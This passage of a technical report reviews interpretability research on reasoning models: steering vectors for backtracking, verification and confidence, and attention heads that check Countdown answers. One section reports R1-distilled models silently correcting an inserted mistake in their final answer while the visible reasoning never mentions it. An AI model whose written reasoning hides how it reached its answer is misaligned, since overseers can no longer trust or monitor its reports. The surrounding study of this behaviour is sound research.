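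For each behaviour and layer, they took the difference in means between the labelled passages and the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage, so that the vector would also cover the moment at which the model turns to the behaviour. This gave them one candidate vector per layer. To choose among the layers, they estimated how much each candidate would change the model's next-token prediction if they added it just before a labelled passage. Rerunning the model for every layer and passage would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which replaces the rerun with a gradient:

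$$\Delta L \approx u^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} .$$

Here $L$ measures the change in the prediction, and the gradient describes how $L$ responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state $h$. If the gradient is (0.2, 0.1) and the vector $u$ is (3, 0), the estimated effect is 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6. The researchers averaged the size of this effect over all passages with a given label and picked the layer with the highest average, ignoring early layers where the vectors mostly matched particular tokens. They chose layer 12 for all four behaviours in the 8B model, layers 15 to 18 in the 1.5B model, and layers 24 and 29 in the 14B model.

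A high score means that the vector changes the prediction a lot, but not necessarily towards backtracking. The formula as published would also give every layer a score of zero. Venhoff and colleagues name KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, as their $L$. The divergence from the unedited prediction is zero when there is no edit and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero. They presumably used a related measure in practice.

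On 50 new tasks, adding a vector increased the share of tokens that showed its behaviour, and subtracting the vector reduced it. The sizes of these changes appear only in a chart. The paper reports no steering with a random vector of equal length, so the experiment reaches grade 2 (editable) but not grade 3 (specific). GPT-4o provided both the labels used to build the vectors and the measurements used to test them. In a published example, it labels a sentence as backtracking when the model writes "Wait" and refines its reading of a riddle without really dropping an approach. Such an error would affect the vector and its test in the same way, so the test couldn't reveal it.

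### How different are the vectors?

Venhoff and colleagues compared their vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. Most pairs had low similarity. The main exception was the vectors for uncertainty and backtracking, which had a moderate positive similarity in both models they compared. Based on their steering results, they still describe the two as fundamentally different mechanisms.

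But the steering results don't establish that, because the researchers tested each vector only on the behaviour it came from. We don't know how much the backtracking vector also changes uncertainty. Finding out would require steering with each vector in turn and counting all the behaviours each time. If the backtracking vector increased uncertainty as much as it increased backtracking, it would be hard to call it specific, whatever its angle to the uncertainty vector. Low similarity between vectors is also weak evidence by itself, since unrelated directions in such large spaces are usually close to a right angle.

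In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind CREST) looked for directions without choosing the behaviours in advance. Their method, RISE, trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each hidden state by adding up a few of them. They trained it on hidden states from the ends of steps in the distilled 1.5B model's solutions. After training, they asked GPT-5 to label the steps as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking (switching approach) or other, and checked which learned directions were most active for each label.

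The directions for reflection and backtracking were clearly separate from those for other steps, but much less separate from each other. Reflection is close to what this report calls verification, so this is some evidence that verification and backtracking share part of their representation. The overlap could instead come from shared vocabulary, since "Wait" often introduces both.

### A direction from before reasoning training

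Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied where a backtracking vector comes from. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with no reasoning training, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made from it. They collected 300 of the distilled model's chains of thought and had GPT-4o mark the backtracking sentences. They then ran both models on the same text and computed a difference-in-means vector from each model's hidden states at layer 10.

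They used tokens from shortly before the backtracking began. A window from 13 to 8 tokens earlier worked best, outperforming the backtracking sentence itself. This window usually falls at the start of the preceding sentence, before the model has written "Wait", so the vector can't simply reflect that the word has appeared.

The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the distilled model's hidden states made it write far more backtracking words, but adding either one to the base model's hidden states did not. As in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, the size of the effect appears only in charts.

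They also tried five other additions to the distilled model's hidden states:

| Addition | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Average hidden state | Whether a large push in a common direction is enough |
| Random noise | Whether any disturbance is enough |
| A multiple of the hidden state itself | Whether greater length is enough |
| Vector for deduction | Whether any reasoning vector is enough |
| Vector for restating the task | The same |

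The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than all five, so this experiment comes close to grade 3. Random noise also produced some extra backtracking, and the text stayed coherent. Later layers may process a disturbed hidden state as a sign of an error, though Ward and colleagues do not establish the cause.

Adding the same vector at the same layer has an effect in only one of the two models. The simplest explanation is that the base model already computes this signal when it processes suitable text, and that reasoning training changed how later layers use it. If so, backtracking depends on both the direction and the components that respond to it, which could be a few heads or MLPs, or hundreds. One could test this by combining the base model's first ten layers with the distilled model's later layers, or the reverse, and seeing which combination responds to the vector.

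*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that base models already have these reasoning abilities and that training teaches the models when to use them. Ward and colleagues' experiment supports only part of this, because it shows that the base model has a signal related to backtracking but doesn't show that the model can backtrack well.

The researchers' outcome measure, a count of words such as "wait" and "hmm", could also miss signs of doubt. Kou and colleagues found that models mostly pick up "wait" from other models' reasoning, so a steered base model might express doubt in different words.

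### Does the vector just produce "Wait"?

A steering vector could raise the score of "Wait" directly, without affecting anything like a decision to backtrack. Ward and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which takes the model's final step of converting activations into word scores and applies it to earlier activations. They averaged the scores that each vector gave to tokens containing "wait" or "but". The base model's layer-10 vector did not noticeably boost these tokens. Vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at producing backtracking.

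This rules out a direct push towards the word, but not an indirect one. The vector passes through 22 more layers, and one of them could convert it into a push towards "Wait". A better test would prevent the model from writing any of the usual words and check whether steering still makes it change its approach.

As steering gets stronger, "wait" becomes a less reliable sign of backtracking, at least by GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest strengths tested. When the researchers read the text themselves, they judged about 83% of the keyword sentences to be real backtracking. They attributed some of the disagreement to GPT-4o labelling backtracking as uncertainty.

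The direction was also a poor predictor of backtracking. In unsteered text, it was active almost everywhere, including many places with no backtracking, and it was sometimes absent when the model did backtrack. Steering with the direction can therefore change the behavior, even though its activity barely predicts it. The usual worry about probes is the reverse, that they find directions that predict a behavior without affecting it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model combines several signals. For example, a model might backtrack when three signals add up to more than 10. If they are at 4, 3 and 1, raising one of them by 1 does nothing, while raising it by 3 triggers backtracking. This would explain why the vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and why one signal alone predicts so little.

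### Backtracking or low confidence?

Ward and colleagues considered whether their vector might represent uncertainty, but they call these investigations inconclusive in a shorter account of the work. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by building a confidence vector without using any examples of backtracking, then checking whether it could steer backtracking.

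The experiments used three 32B reasoning models and focused on answer proposals, sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. After each proposal, the text "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" was added, and the probabilities of the ten digits gave an expected score. The confidence vector is the difference in means between high-confidence and low-confidence proposals. For comparison, a commitment vector was built from the difference between final proposals, after which the model stops, and earlier ones, after which it usually continues.

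They then added and subtracted each vector where the model proposed an answer. The table shows how much the two results differ in the probability that the next word is one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", and in the model's stated confidence.

| Model | Vector | Gap in probability of a backtracking word | Gap in stated confidence (0–9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 58.5 points | 4.7 |
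| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 55.6 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 64.5 points | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 64.1 points | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Confidence | 74.4 points | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Commitment | 81.4 points | 0.6 |

The confidence vector changed the probability of backtracking about as much as the commitment vector did, but the commitment vector had little effect on stated confidence. This difference suggests that confidence is one of the things that determine whether the model continues, while the commitment vector represents something closer to the decision itself or the word the model produces. Consistent with this, the confidence vector affected backtracking most in the middle of the network, while the commitment vector remained effective through the final layers.

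The effect extends beyond one word. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering from an earlier proposal onwards, raising confidence removed 4.2 later proposals and about 1,300 tokens on average, while lowering it added 4.8 proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little.

The backtracking that Cheng and colleagues describe is mostly verification in the sense used here. In 84% to 89% of the responses, the model proposed the same answer about five to nine times and never proposed a different one. It was checking an answer and returning to it rather than abandoning an approach. The confidence vector is therefore good evidence that a direction can control repeated verification, but that direction doesn't seem to be specific to verification.

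### A vector for noticing errors

A model that checks more often doesn't necessarily notice more errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for a direction connected with noticing errors. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a chain of thought for each problem, make one arithmetic mistake and stop immediately. Four reasoning models then continued from the mistake, and the researchers compared the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer with the correct answer.

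One of the problems was the egg problem that Yan and colleagues also used. The inserted opening contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continues from 6 and calculates that the woman earns $20. In its final answer, it writes 3 + 4 = 7 and gives the correct amount, $18, without mentioning a mistake. The three R1-distilled models corrected the mistake only in the final answer on 55% to 77% of the GSM8K problems, and openly on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected it openly on 42.7% and only in the final answer on 20.1%.

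Phan and colleagues interpret the silent corrections as a hidden ability to detect errors. A simpler explanation is that these models write out a full solution after the reasoning and add 3 and 4 again in the process, which doesn't require detecting the error. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and the R1 models still recovered on 41% to 67% of the problems. But the reasoning still contained the 3 and the 4, so the models could recalculate from those. Ending the reasoning right after the mistake raised the recovery rate to between 67% and 81% across all four models, as one would expect if the final answer is largely a fresh attempt.

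When the problems were given new numbers, names and settings, the models still recovered silently on 49% to 72% of them. This is a good answer to another objection, that the models had memorised the problems.

The critique vector is the average hidden state over the final answer when the model recovered from an inserted mistake, minus the average when it solved the same problem normally. In the first case, the answer also follows a faulty chain of thought that another model began, so the vector may reflect more than error detection. To test for this, Phan and colleagues trained a probe to separate the two cases and applied it to answers in which the model had not recovered. The probe classified 64% to 68% of these as recovered. That share should have been near zero if the probe detected only recovery and near 100% if it detected only faulty reasoning, so it probably picks up some of both.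 The critique vector comes from the same contrast and may also mix the two.

They then steered the models on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the model has to find the first wrong paragraph in a solution or report that there is none:

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Change when subtracting the vector | Change when adding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | −4.2 points | +2.5 points |
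| R1-Distill 8B | 40.5% | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 72.1% | −1.6 | +1.8 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 75.7% | −2.7 | +2.2 |

The effects are small but consistent, and they are similar on BIG-Bench Mistake, which includes other kinds of logical reasoning. The combined score improved even in the few cases where steering made the models worse at recognising correct solutions, which suggests that steering did more than make them report errors more readily. The effect was much larger on problems with inserted mistakes, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% when the vector was added and fell to just over 50% when it was removed.

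As a control, the researchers steered with the model's input embedding for the word "wrong", and the effects were small and inconsistent. This is a weak control because an input embedding is probably much shorter than a vector from the middle of the network. A random vector as long as the one from the middle of the network would have been better.

The logit lens also links the vector to tokens such as "Wait" and "however" at layer 57 of the 32B model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" at layer 29 of Qwen3-4B. But the steering used layers 44 and 21, respectively, so these tokens are only indirect evidence about the vectors that produced the steering effects.

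### Most keyword points are chancy

All of these methods depend on choosing points in a text where the model supposedly shows a behaviour. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested the points that would be chosen by SEAL, the keyword-based method that FlowSteer builds on. They took 541 paragraphs with reflection or transition keywords from the distilled 1.5B model's solutions to 100 problems. They cut the text off just before each paragraph and let the model continue ten times from each cut.

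For 292 of the 541 paragraphs, the behaviour didn't reappear in any of the ten continuations. On average, it reappeared in 16.7% of the continuations. Only 36 paragraphs reached the 80% threshold, and the researchers call the other 93.3% unstable.

An unstable point isn't necessarily a false one. If the model has a 20% chance of checking its work and does check it, the check is real, although the state before it may look much like the state before an ordinary step. Zhuang and colleagues describe the hidden state at point $b$ as

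$$h_b = z_b\,\delta + \mu_b + \epsilon_b ,$$

where $\delta$ is the direction of the behaviour, $z_b$ is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 otherwise, $\mu_b$ depends on the context and $\epsilon_b$ is noise. If the average chance of commitment is 0.167, the average hidden state contains only a sixth of $\delta$. Keeping only the 36 stable points raises this to about nine tenths.

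Their filtered vector worked better than SEAL's. On MATH-500, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 18.2% without steering, 42.6% with SEAL's vector and 49.6% with the filtered one. Vectors from 36 randomly chosen points averaged 42.5%, so the gain came from the choice of points, not their number. They chose the 80% threshold using the same test problems, which probably inflates the result a little.

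The random control is also a clue to why the filter helps. Cutting 541 points to 36 makes the noise in an average nearly four times as large, but the random vectors did as well as SEAL's, so noise doesn't seem to be what limits SEAL. More likely, SEAL's vector contains some constant difference between the two kinds of paragraph, such as their usual position in a solution, which averaging over more points can't remove. The filter may strengthen the behaviour relative to that difference, or the stable points may be a special kind, such as places where the model has just reached an answer.

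The accuracy figures may also overstate how much better the vector captures reflection. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, SEAL reduced reflection keywords per response from 39.1 to 10.3, and the method with both the filter and a correction for the question's topic reduced them to 10.7. The responses did get shorter, from 1,103 words to 1,008, which makes them more likely to finish within the limit.

For other methods, the consequences depend on where they read the activations. A vector taken from the tokens before a keyword, such as Ward and colleagues' vector, is fully exposed to this problem if most decisions to write "Wait" are close to chance. Their labels came from GPT-4o rather than from keywords, but that doesn't make the decisions less random. CREST reads the activations at the blank line after a step that contains a keyword. Instability doesn't make its labels wrong, because the step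 has already happened by then, even if it was unlikely beforehand.

### What happens when the direction is removed?

The RISE experiments include the most direct removal test. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues discarded directions that were active for several behaviours and averaged the remaining reflection directions into one vector. They then ablated this vector from the hidden state at the last token of every step. Reflection became less frequent in both models they tested, the distilled 1.5B model and Qwen3-8B, but didn't disappear in either.

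The directions came from the last layer. If the edit was also made there, it can have directly affected only the first token of the next step, because no later layer processes the change and no later token can attend to it. The edit would then work by making the model less likely to open a step with a word such as "Wait". A different first word could still change the rest of the step, but that wouldn't be evidence that the model had lost whatever makes it check.

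Models can also check their work without using words like "Wait". *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce needless reflection by suppressing "Wait" when the model gave it a low probability. Other tokens could still introduce useful reflection.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found something similar with a steering vector. The method uses one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. At 35 points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, Vitenko changed the description so that it predicted an ordinary next step, then averaged the resulting changes in the hidden state into one vector. Adding this vector at paragraph breaks cut the tokens used on GSM8K by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. In one example, however, the steered model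 still checked its work without using any doubt words. In another, a ban on doubt words led the model to check its work in Chinese.

The vector also doesn't distinguish useful checks from useless ones. Vitenko trained a probe that predicted fairly well whether the next paragraph would contain a check that corrected a wrong answer. But two attempts to make the steering more selective didn't improve the tradeoff between accuracy and length. This suggests that the hidden state contains information about which checks are useful, but that steering with a single fixed vector affects useful and useless checks together.

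None of these experiments shows that the directions are necessary (grade 4). Verification and backtracking decline when researchers steer against the relevant directions, but some of each remains, possibly in forms that a keyword count would miss.

### Other tasks and other models

The vectors transfer between tasks fairly well. Cheng and colleagues computed a confidence vector from each of five datasets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. Within each model, every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The vectors that steered backtracking best came from mathematics, and they worked on nearly all the other datasets. Phan and colleagues' critique vector, computed from grade-school word problems, also improved error detection on olympiad mathematics and non-mathematical logic. These results are evidence against a model using quite different directions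 for the same behaviour in different subjects, at least for confidence and error detection. There is no comparable test for backtracking in the stricter sense of abandoning an approach.

A vector from one model can also work in closely related models. Zhuang and colleagues applied their vector, unchanged, to two other 1.5B models with the same architecture and similar training data. Under the same 4,096-token limit, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.2% to 81.6% in one and from 72.6% to 81.2% in the other. Models of different sizes have hidden states of different dimensions, so the vector must be translated. Vitenko fitted a map from the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B to those of larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235B parameters, and tuned the steering strength for each model. The translated vector reduced token use by 30% to 35% on ordinary maths problems at every size, but accuracy on competition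 problems fell by 3 to 7 percentage points.

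## What does a verification circuit traced part by part show?

Switching off three of the 576 attention heads in a small model trained only on Countdown stops it from recognising its own correct solutions. The three heads attend to the target number in the prompt, and their output activates parts of later MLPs that promote words such as "success". Lee, Sun and colleagues traced these steps in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) by studying both heads and directions in the same model, which neither CREST nor Manifold Steering does. But the check they traced only compares two numbers, and the same approach gives a much less clear result in a general reasoning model.

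### A model that labels every attempt

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with the recipe DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. This is reinforcement learning with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Training of this kind tends to make a model's output less varied. That is usually a drawback, but it helped here, because the model settled into a rigid format. It tries one combination after another and labels each one either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. With the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it made five attempts:

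| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Label | True result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 | 6 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 | 46 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 | 34 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 | 74 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works | 28 |

The labels show where each check happens, so the researchers don't need keywords or a second model to find it. They also know that each check requires the target, which attention heads have to retrieve from the prompt. If the model were judging a claim from general knowledge, they wouldn't know in advance which tokens to watch.

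The experiments examine how this model determines whether an attempt is correct. Because it checks every attempt, they can't explain what causes a model to check.

### Working back from the verdict

Lee and colleagues started with the model's output, applying the logit lens just before the model writes "this" or "not" and averaging over 300 samples. For correct attempts, the top word is "SUCCESS" in layers 27 to 30, "yes" in layers 31 and 32, and "this" only from layer 33 onwards. For failed attempts, the top word in layers 26 to 30 is a Chinese expression for "does not conform" or "not". The late layers therefore seem to represent success or failure before the model selects a particular word for it.

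Next they trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the verdict, using 327,680 hidden states from the point where the model has finished its result and is about to write an opening bracket. The bracket comes next whatever the verdict, so the probe can't succeed by detecting the next token, as Manifold Steering's overthinking direction might. Accuracy mostly stays above 90% after the first few layers. The researchers don't report how many examples had each label, which makes that figure harder to interpret. If four attempts in five failed, a probe that always predicted "not" would score 80%.

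The probe gives one direction for "solved" and one for "unsolved", and adding either to the hidden state can change the model's verdict. With the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and the target 46, the steered model reached 52, wrote "Yes, we got it!" and submitted that equation. In another case it accepted a wrong result, repeated it, then wrote "No luck" and carried on. The researchers made these edits in layers 24 to 36, so they could change the verdict without using heads in the middle of the network. However, they treat this experiment as a side issue and give only three examples.

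To find out what writes these directions, they turned to the MLPs. Qwen2.5 uses a gated version of the MLP described earlier, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors $v_j$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j m_j\, v_j, \qquad m_j = g(w_j^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_j^{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad g(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Each unit $j$ reads the hidden state through two vectors, $w_j^{\text{gate}}$ and $w_j^{\text{up}}$, and writes along a third, $v_j$. If the hidden state has two dimensions, $w_j^{\text{gate}}$ might read the first number and $w_j^{\text{up}}$ the second. For the state (2, 1), the unit's activation is then $g(2) \times 1$, or about 1.76, so it adds $1.76\,v_j$ to the residual stream. For (−2, 1), the activation is about −0.24, so the unit adds a smaller vector in the opposite direction.

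In each layer, Lee and colleagues picked the 50 output vectors most similar to the "solved" direction and the 50 most similar to the "unsolved" one. Many of these success and failure vectors have an obvious meaning when compared with the model's vocabulary. One in layer 30 is closest to words such as "correctly" and "accurately", and its exact opposite is closest to "wrong" and "incorrect". One in layer 26 is closest to Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough". The failure vectors tend to match Chinese words and the success vectors English ones, a pattern the researchers note but don't explain.

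These vectors account for only part of the verdict. When Lee and colleagues set the success vectors to zero, the probability of "this" after a correct attempt fell from 0.98 to 0.70, and "this" remained the most likely word. (Two captions in the paper give 0.54 and 0.51 instead, but "this" stays ahead in both.)

### Working forward from the target

Starting from the input end, Lee and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the target in the prompt when the model has just produced a correct result. They kept every head that gives the target at least 10% of its attention. In a text of 200 tokens, evenly spread attention would give it 0.5%. Thirty-three of the 576 heads met this threshold, all but one of them in layer 22 or earlier. Lee and colleagues call these previous-token heads because they attend to an earlier occurrence of the number the model has just written.

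Most of these heads come before the MLP units whose output vectors have a clear meaning, which are mainly in the second half of the network. A head could therefore retrieve the target and write something that makes the later success units fire. To test this, the researchers scored how well each head's output matches what those units read:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g\big(w_j^{\text{gate}}\, W_O W_V\big)\cdot\big(w_j^{\text{up}}\, W_O W_V\big).$$

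The product $W_O W_V$ describes how a head converts what it reads into what it writes. If the earlier unit's gate responds to the first number, a head that writes (2, 1) activates it strongly, while a head that writes (−2, 1) does not. The score uses only the model's weights, so it estimates what a head could do to the success units in general. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores interactions between heads and any changes the layers in between might make to the signal.

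They describe the set of states that activate all the success units as a polytope, a region with flat sides. The term is slightly inaccurate because two negative readings also multiply to a positive activation. If (2, 1) activates a unit, (−2, −1) does too, though more weakly, so each unit's region is a pair of opposite wedges. This doesn't affect the ranking of heads.

### Switching parts off

The main experiment uses 300 problems that the model originally solved and labelled correctly. The model writes 100 tokens for each, and whenever a label is due, the researchers switch off some of its parts. They count the intervention as a full success if the model never accepts its correct solution, and as a partial success if it first rejects the solution but then presents it as the answer.

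With all 33 heads off, the intervention succeeded almost every time. To find a smaller set, Lee and colleagues ranked the heads by score and switched them off one by one until the model failed on every problem. This took three heads, which were heads 10, 11 and 14 in layer 17, about halfway through the network. In the published example, the numbers are 11, 5 and 68 and the target is 62. The model correctly calculates that 68 − 11 + 5 is 62, labels the result "not 62", and keeps trying other combinations.

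Switching off the three heads also reduced the activations of most of the leading success units to about zero or below, as expected if the heads normally drive those units. Switching off the MLP vectors directly had less effect. Removing both success and failure vectors had a larger effect than removing the success vectors alone, even though a failure vector should favour rejection. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small negative activations of inactive units. After a correct attempt, a failure unit might have an activation of −0.24, which adds the opposite of "wrong" to the hidden state and so slightly favours acceptance. Removing the failure vectors also removes that support.

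Neither MLP edit disabled verification as reliably as switching off three heads, so the heads must also act through some other route. They might activate MLP units outside the selected set, or write directly along the direction for "this". To find out, one could switch off the heads while holding the success units at their original activations. If the model then accepted its correct solutions again, the heads would be acting mainly through those units. Lee and colleagues don't report this test.

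### How secure is the number three?

The smallest set depends on how one ranks the heads. Lee and colleagues tried seven rankings and counted how many heads they had to switch off before verification failed on every problem, including partial successes:

| Ranking | Heads needed |
| --- | --- |
| Match with 200 success vectors | 3 |
| Match with 100 success vectors | 6 |
| Match with 300 success vectors | 12 |
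| Match with 50 success vectors | 15 |
| Attention to the target | 8 |
| Similarity to the success units' average reading vector | 17 |
| Similarity to the probe direction | 17 |

(The paper gives the number of heads in the second row as 100 but lists only six.) Head 14 of layer 17 appears in all seven sets, and heads 10 and 11 each appear in six. The set ranked by attention leaves out head 11, and the one ranked by similarity to the average reading vector leaves out head 10, yet both sets disable verification, so a set doesn't need all three heads to do so. The attention ranking doesn't use the probe or the MLP vectors but still finds two of the three heads, so the result doesn't depend entirely on using a direction to choose heads.

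The controls are less convincing. Lee and colleagues switched off random sets of 33 or three heads and reported the averages over five draws only in a chart. A random set of three has about an 8% chance of including any head from layer 17. The comparison therefore does little to rule out that switching off any three heads in that layer would have the same effect, for example because the model is sensitive to disturbances there. A better control would use heads from layer 17 that don't attend to the target.

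Huang (2026; not the Huang of Manifold Steering), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied stricter controls to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, as it completed a repeated sequence of four words. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effect on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Switching them off lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers. But the five heads also mattered for an unrelated arithmetic task. Their extra effect on copying was not clearly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274). Heads can therefore have a larger effect than both kinds of comparison set without being specific to the task.

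By this standard, Lee and colleagues' study has gaps. They appear to have chosen the three heads using the same measure and problems they report, and they don't test the heads on another task. Reusing the problems is a small concern, since selection alone is unlikely to produce an effect close to 100%. Huang also found that a common programming mistake removes a mixture of all the heads instead of the intended one. Lee and colleagues avoid this mistake by zeroing the heads' own output weights.

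Zeroing the heads leaves the model in its ordinary "unsolved" state, which is hard to explain by the usual objection that zeroing a component simply breaks the model. With the heads off, the logit lens gives almost the same words and probabilities after a correct attempt as it normally gives after a failed one. In the last layer, for instance, the probability of "not" averages 0.25 in both cases.

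However, the model may default to that state when it has no evidence of a match. Most attempts fail, so "not" is the best guess for a model that can't compare the numbers. All 300 test problems end in a correct solution, so the experiment shows that the model needs the heads to recognise success. It doesn't show that the model needs them to detect failure, because a model that always wrote "not" would label every failed attempt correctly. A follow-up experiment could copy the three heads' outputs from a correct attempt into a failed one and check whether the model then writes "this works".

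On the four grades of evidence, the heads reach grade 4 (necessary) for recognising a correct solution, though support for grade 3 (specific) is weak. The direction reaches only grade 2 (editable) because nobody ablated it, and that grade rests on three examples. The drop in the success units' activations links the heads to the direction. A few heads are needed, and they work at least partly by writing along directions that later MLP units read.

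### Comparing numbers is only part of checking

One of the unsteered examples shows how narrow this kind of verification is. Given the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and the target 46, the model first tries 87 − 38 − 3, which is correct, but it calculates the result as 113 and rejects it. The check correctly compares the written result with the target but misses the faulty subtraction. Monitoring this model with the probe could therefore show whether the model treats the problem as solved, but not whether its arithmetic is right.

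*The Validation Gap* describes a similar weakness. The consistency heads in its four small models attend strongly when the digits of a calculated result and a final answer match. When the same wrong number appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16" followed by a statement that Jane has 16 apples, Qwen-2.5-1.5B handles only about 12% of cases correctly. Yet all four models complete the sum correctly when asked for it. The paper attributes the failure to the models comparing the digits in their middle layers, before the correct sum becomes available in later ones. Adding layer 22's hidden state to layer 1 raised accuracy on these cases by around 81 percentage points.

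Both studies find heads that compare numbers already in the text. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification and contrast it with prior-based verification, which relies on general knowledge. They speculate that prior-based verification uses similar directions but don't know which components would write them. The study also doesn't cover backtracking. After each failed attempt the model moves on to the next combination, but the researchers don't investigate how it chooses one.

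### The same heads in other models

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment in two models without the Countdown training, giving each five worked examples so that it would copy the rigid format. The first was Qwen2.5-3B before any reinforcement learning. Switching off the same 33 heads still disabled verification nearly every time, counting partial successes, but switching off only the three heads from layer 17 was less effective. The researchers suggest that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. The first part is well supported, but the second is less certain because they chose the three heads in the trained model, and a different three might work just as well in the untrained one.

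The more important test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. Lee and colleagues had no probe for it, so they translated their existing one using a linear map between the two models' token embeddings (the vectors that represent vocabulary items). With the translated probe, they found MLP vectors with meanings such as "successfully" and "cannot", similar to those in the small model. But they did not find a small set of heads. With the original 10% attention threshold, switching off the selected heads gave full success on only 0.4% of problems and partial success on 25%. They lowered the threshold to 5%, which selected 552 of the model's 1,920 heads, and then narrowed these to 351, or 18% of the total.

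Even with 351 heads switched off, the model usually corrected itself. It labelled a correct solution as wrong and then wrote something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this as a hint that the model has a larger verification circuit. Alternatively, the same heads could be active again a few tokens later, when the model looks back at what it has written, because the method as they describe it switches them off only when a label is due. The small model's rigid format leaves little room for such corrections. Keeping the heads off for the rest of the response would help decide between these explanations, provided the model could still write sensibly without them.

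Later work on larger reasoning models points to MLPs. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) examines two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20b and 120b, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each of their MLP layers contains many separate networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. The study finds that a small set of experts has a strong causal effect on verification, and that combining their outputs can induce it. Correcting a faulty check or corrupting a sound one also changes how often the model solves the puzzle, so the checks affect the final answer. Attention heads may have mattered so much in Countdown partly because checking an answer there only requires looking up one number, whereas checking a move in the Tower of Hanoi also requires applying the puzzle's rules.

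## Which methods steer better when tested?

Published benchmark scores don't show whether steering attention heads works better than steering the whole hidden state. CREST and Manifold Steering were both tested on two of the same maths benchmarks, and each saved more tokens on one of them. These results are hard to compare because the two groups set different limits on answer length, and the CREST paper cites Manifold Steering but doesn't run it. A third method, Manifold-Guided Attention Steering, scored higher than a head-based method and a hidden-state method in one experiment, but the margins were small enough that chance could explain much of them. The method also targets errors rather than verification.

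### CREST against SEAL and Dynasor

Zhang and colleagues report their fullest results for two of DeepSeek's distilled models, R1-1.5B and R1-7B. They test them on MATH-500, AMC23 (40 problems from a US school competition) and two sets of AIME problems, 30 from 2025 and 90 from 2022 to 2024. They compare CREST with several other training-free methods, and the comparisons with SEAL and Dynasor are the most informative.

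SEAL, the keyword-based method that FlowSteer builds on, is a global-vector method, which means that it adds one vector to the whole hidden state at one layer. Huang and colleagues, who also use it for comparison, give the details. SEAL takes its steps from the model's solutions to 1,000 training problems in the MATH dataset, and the vector is the difference in means at layer 20:

$$S = \bar{h}_{\text{execution}} - \bar{h}_{\text{reflection or transition}}, \qquad h' = h + S .$$

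SEAL makes this edit only at blank lines, as CREST does.

Dynasor interrupts the model at regular intervals, asks for a final answer, and ends the reasoning once the answers are consistent enough. It does not change the model's activations.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model and test | Unsteered | SEAL | Dynasor | CREST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
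| R1-1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.0 (5,497) | 81.6 (4,150) | 89.0 (3,267) | 84.8 (4,106) |
| R1-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 20.0 (15,974) | 16.7 (17,153) | 28.0 (12,412) | 30.0 (11,101) |
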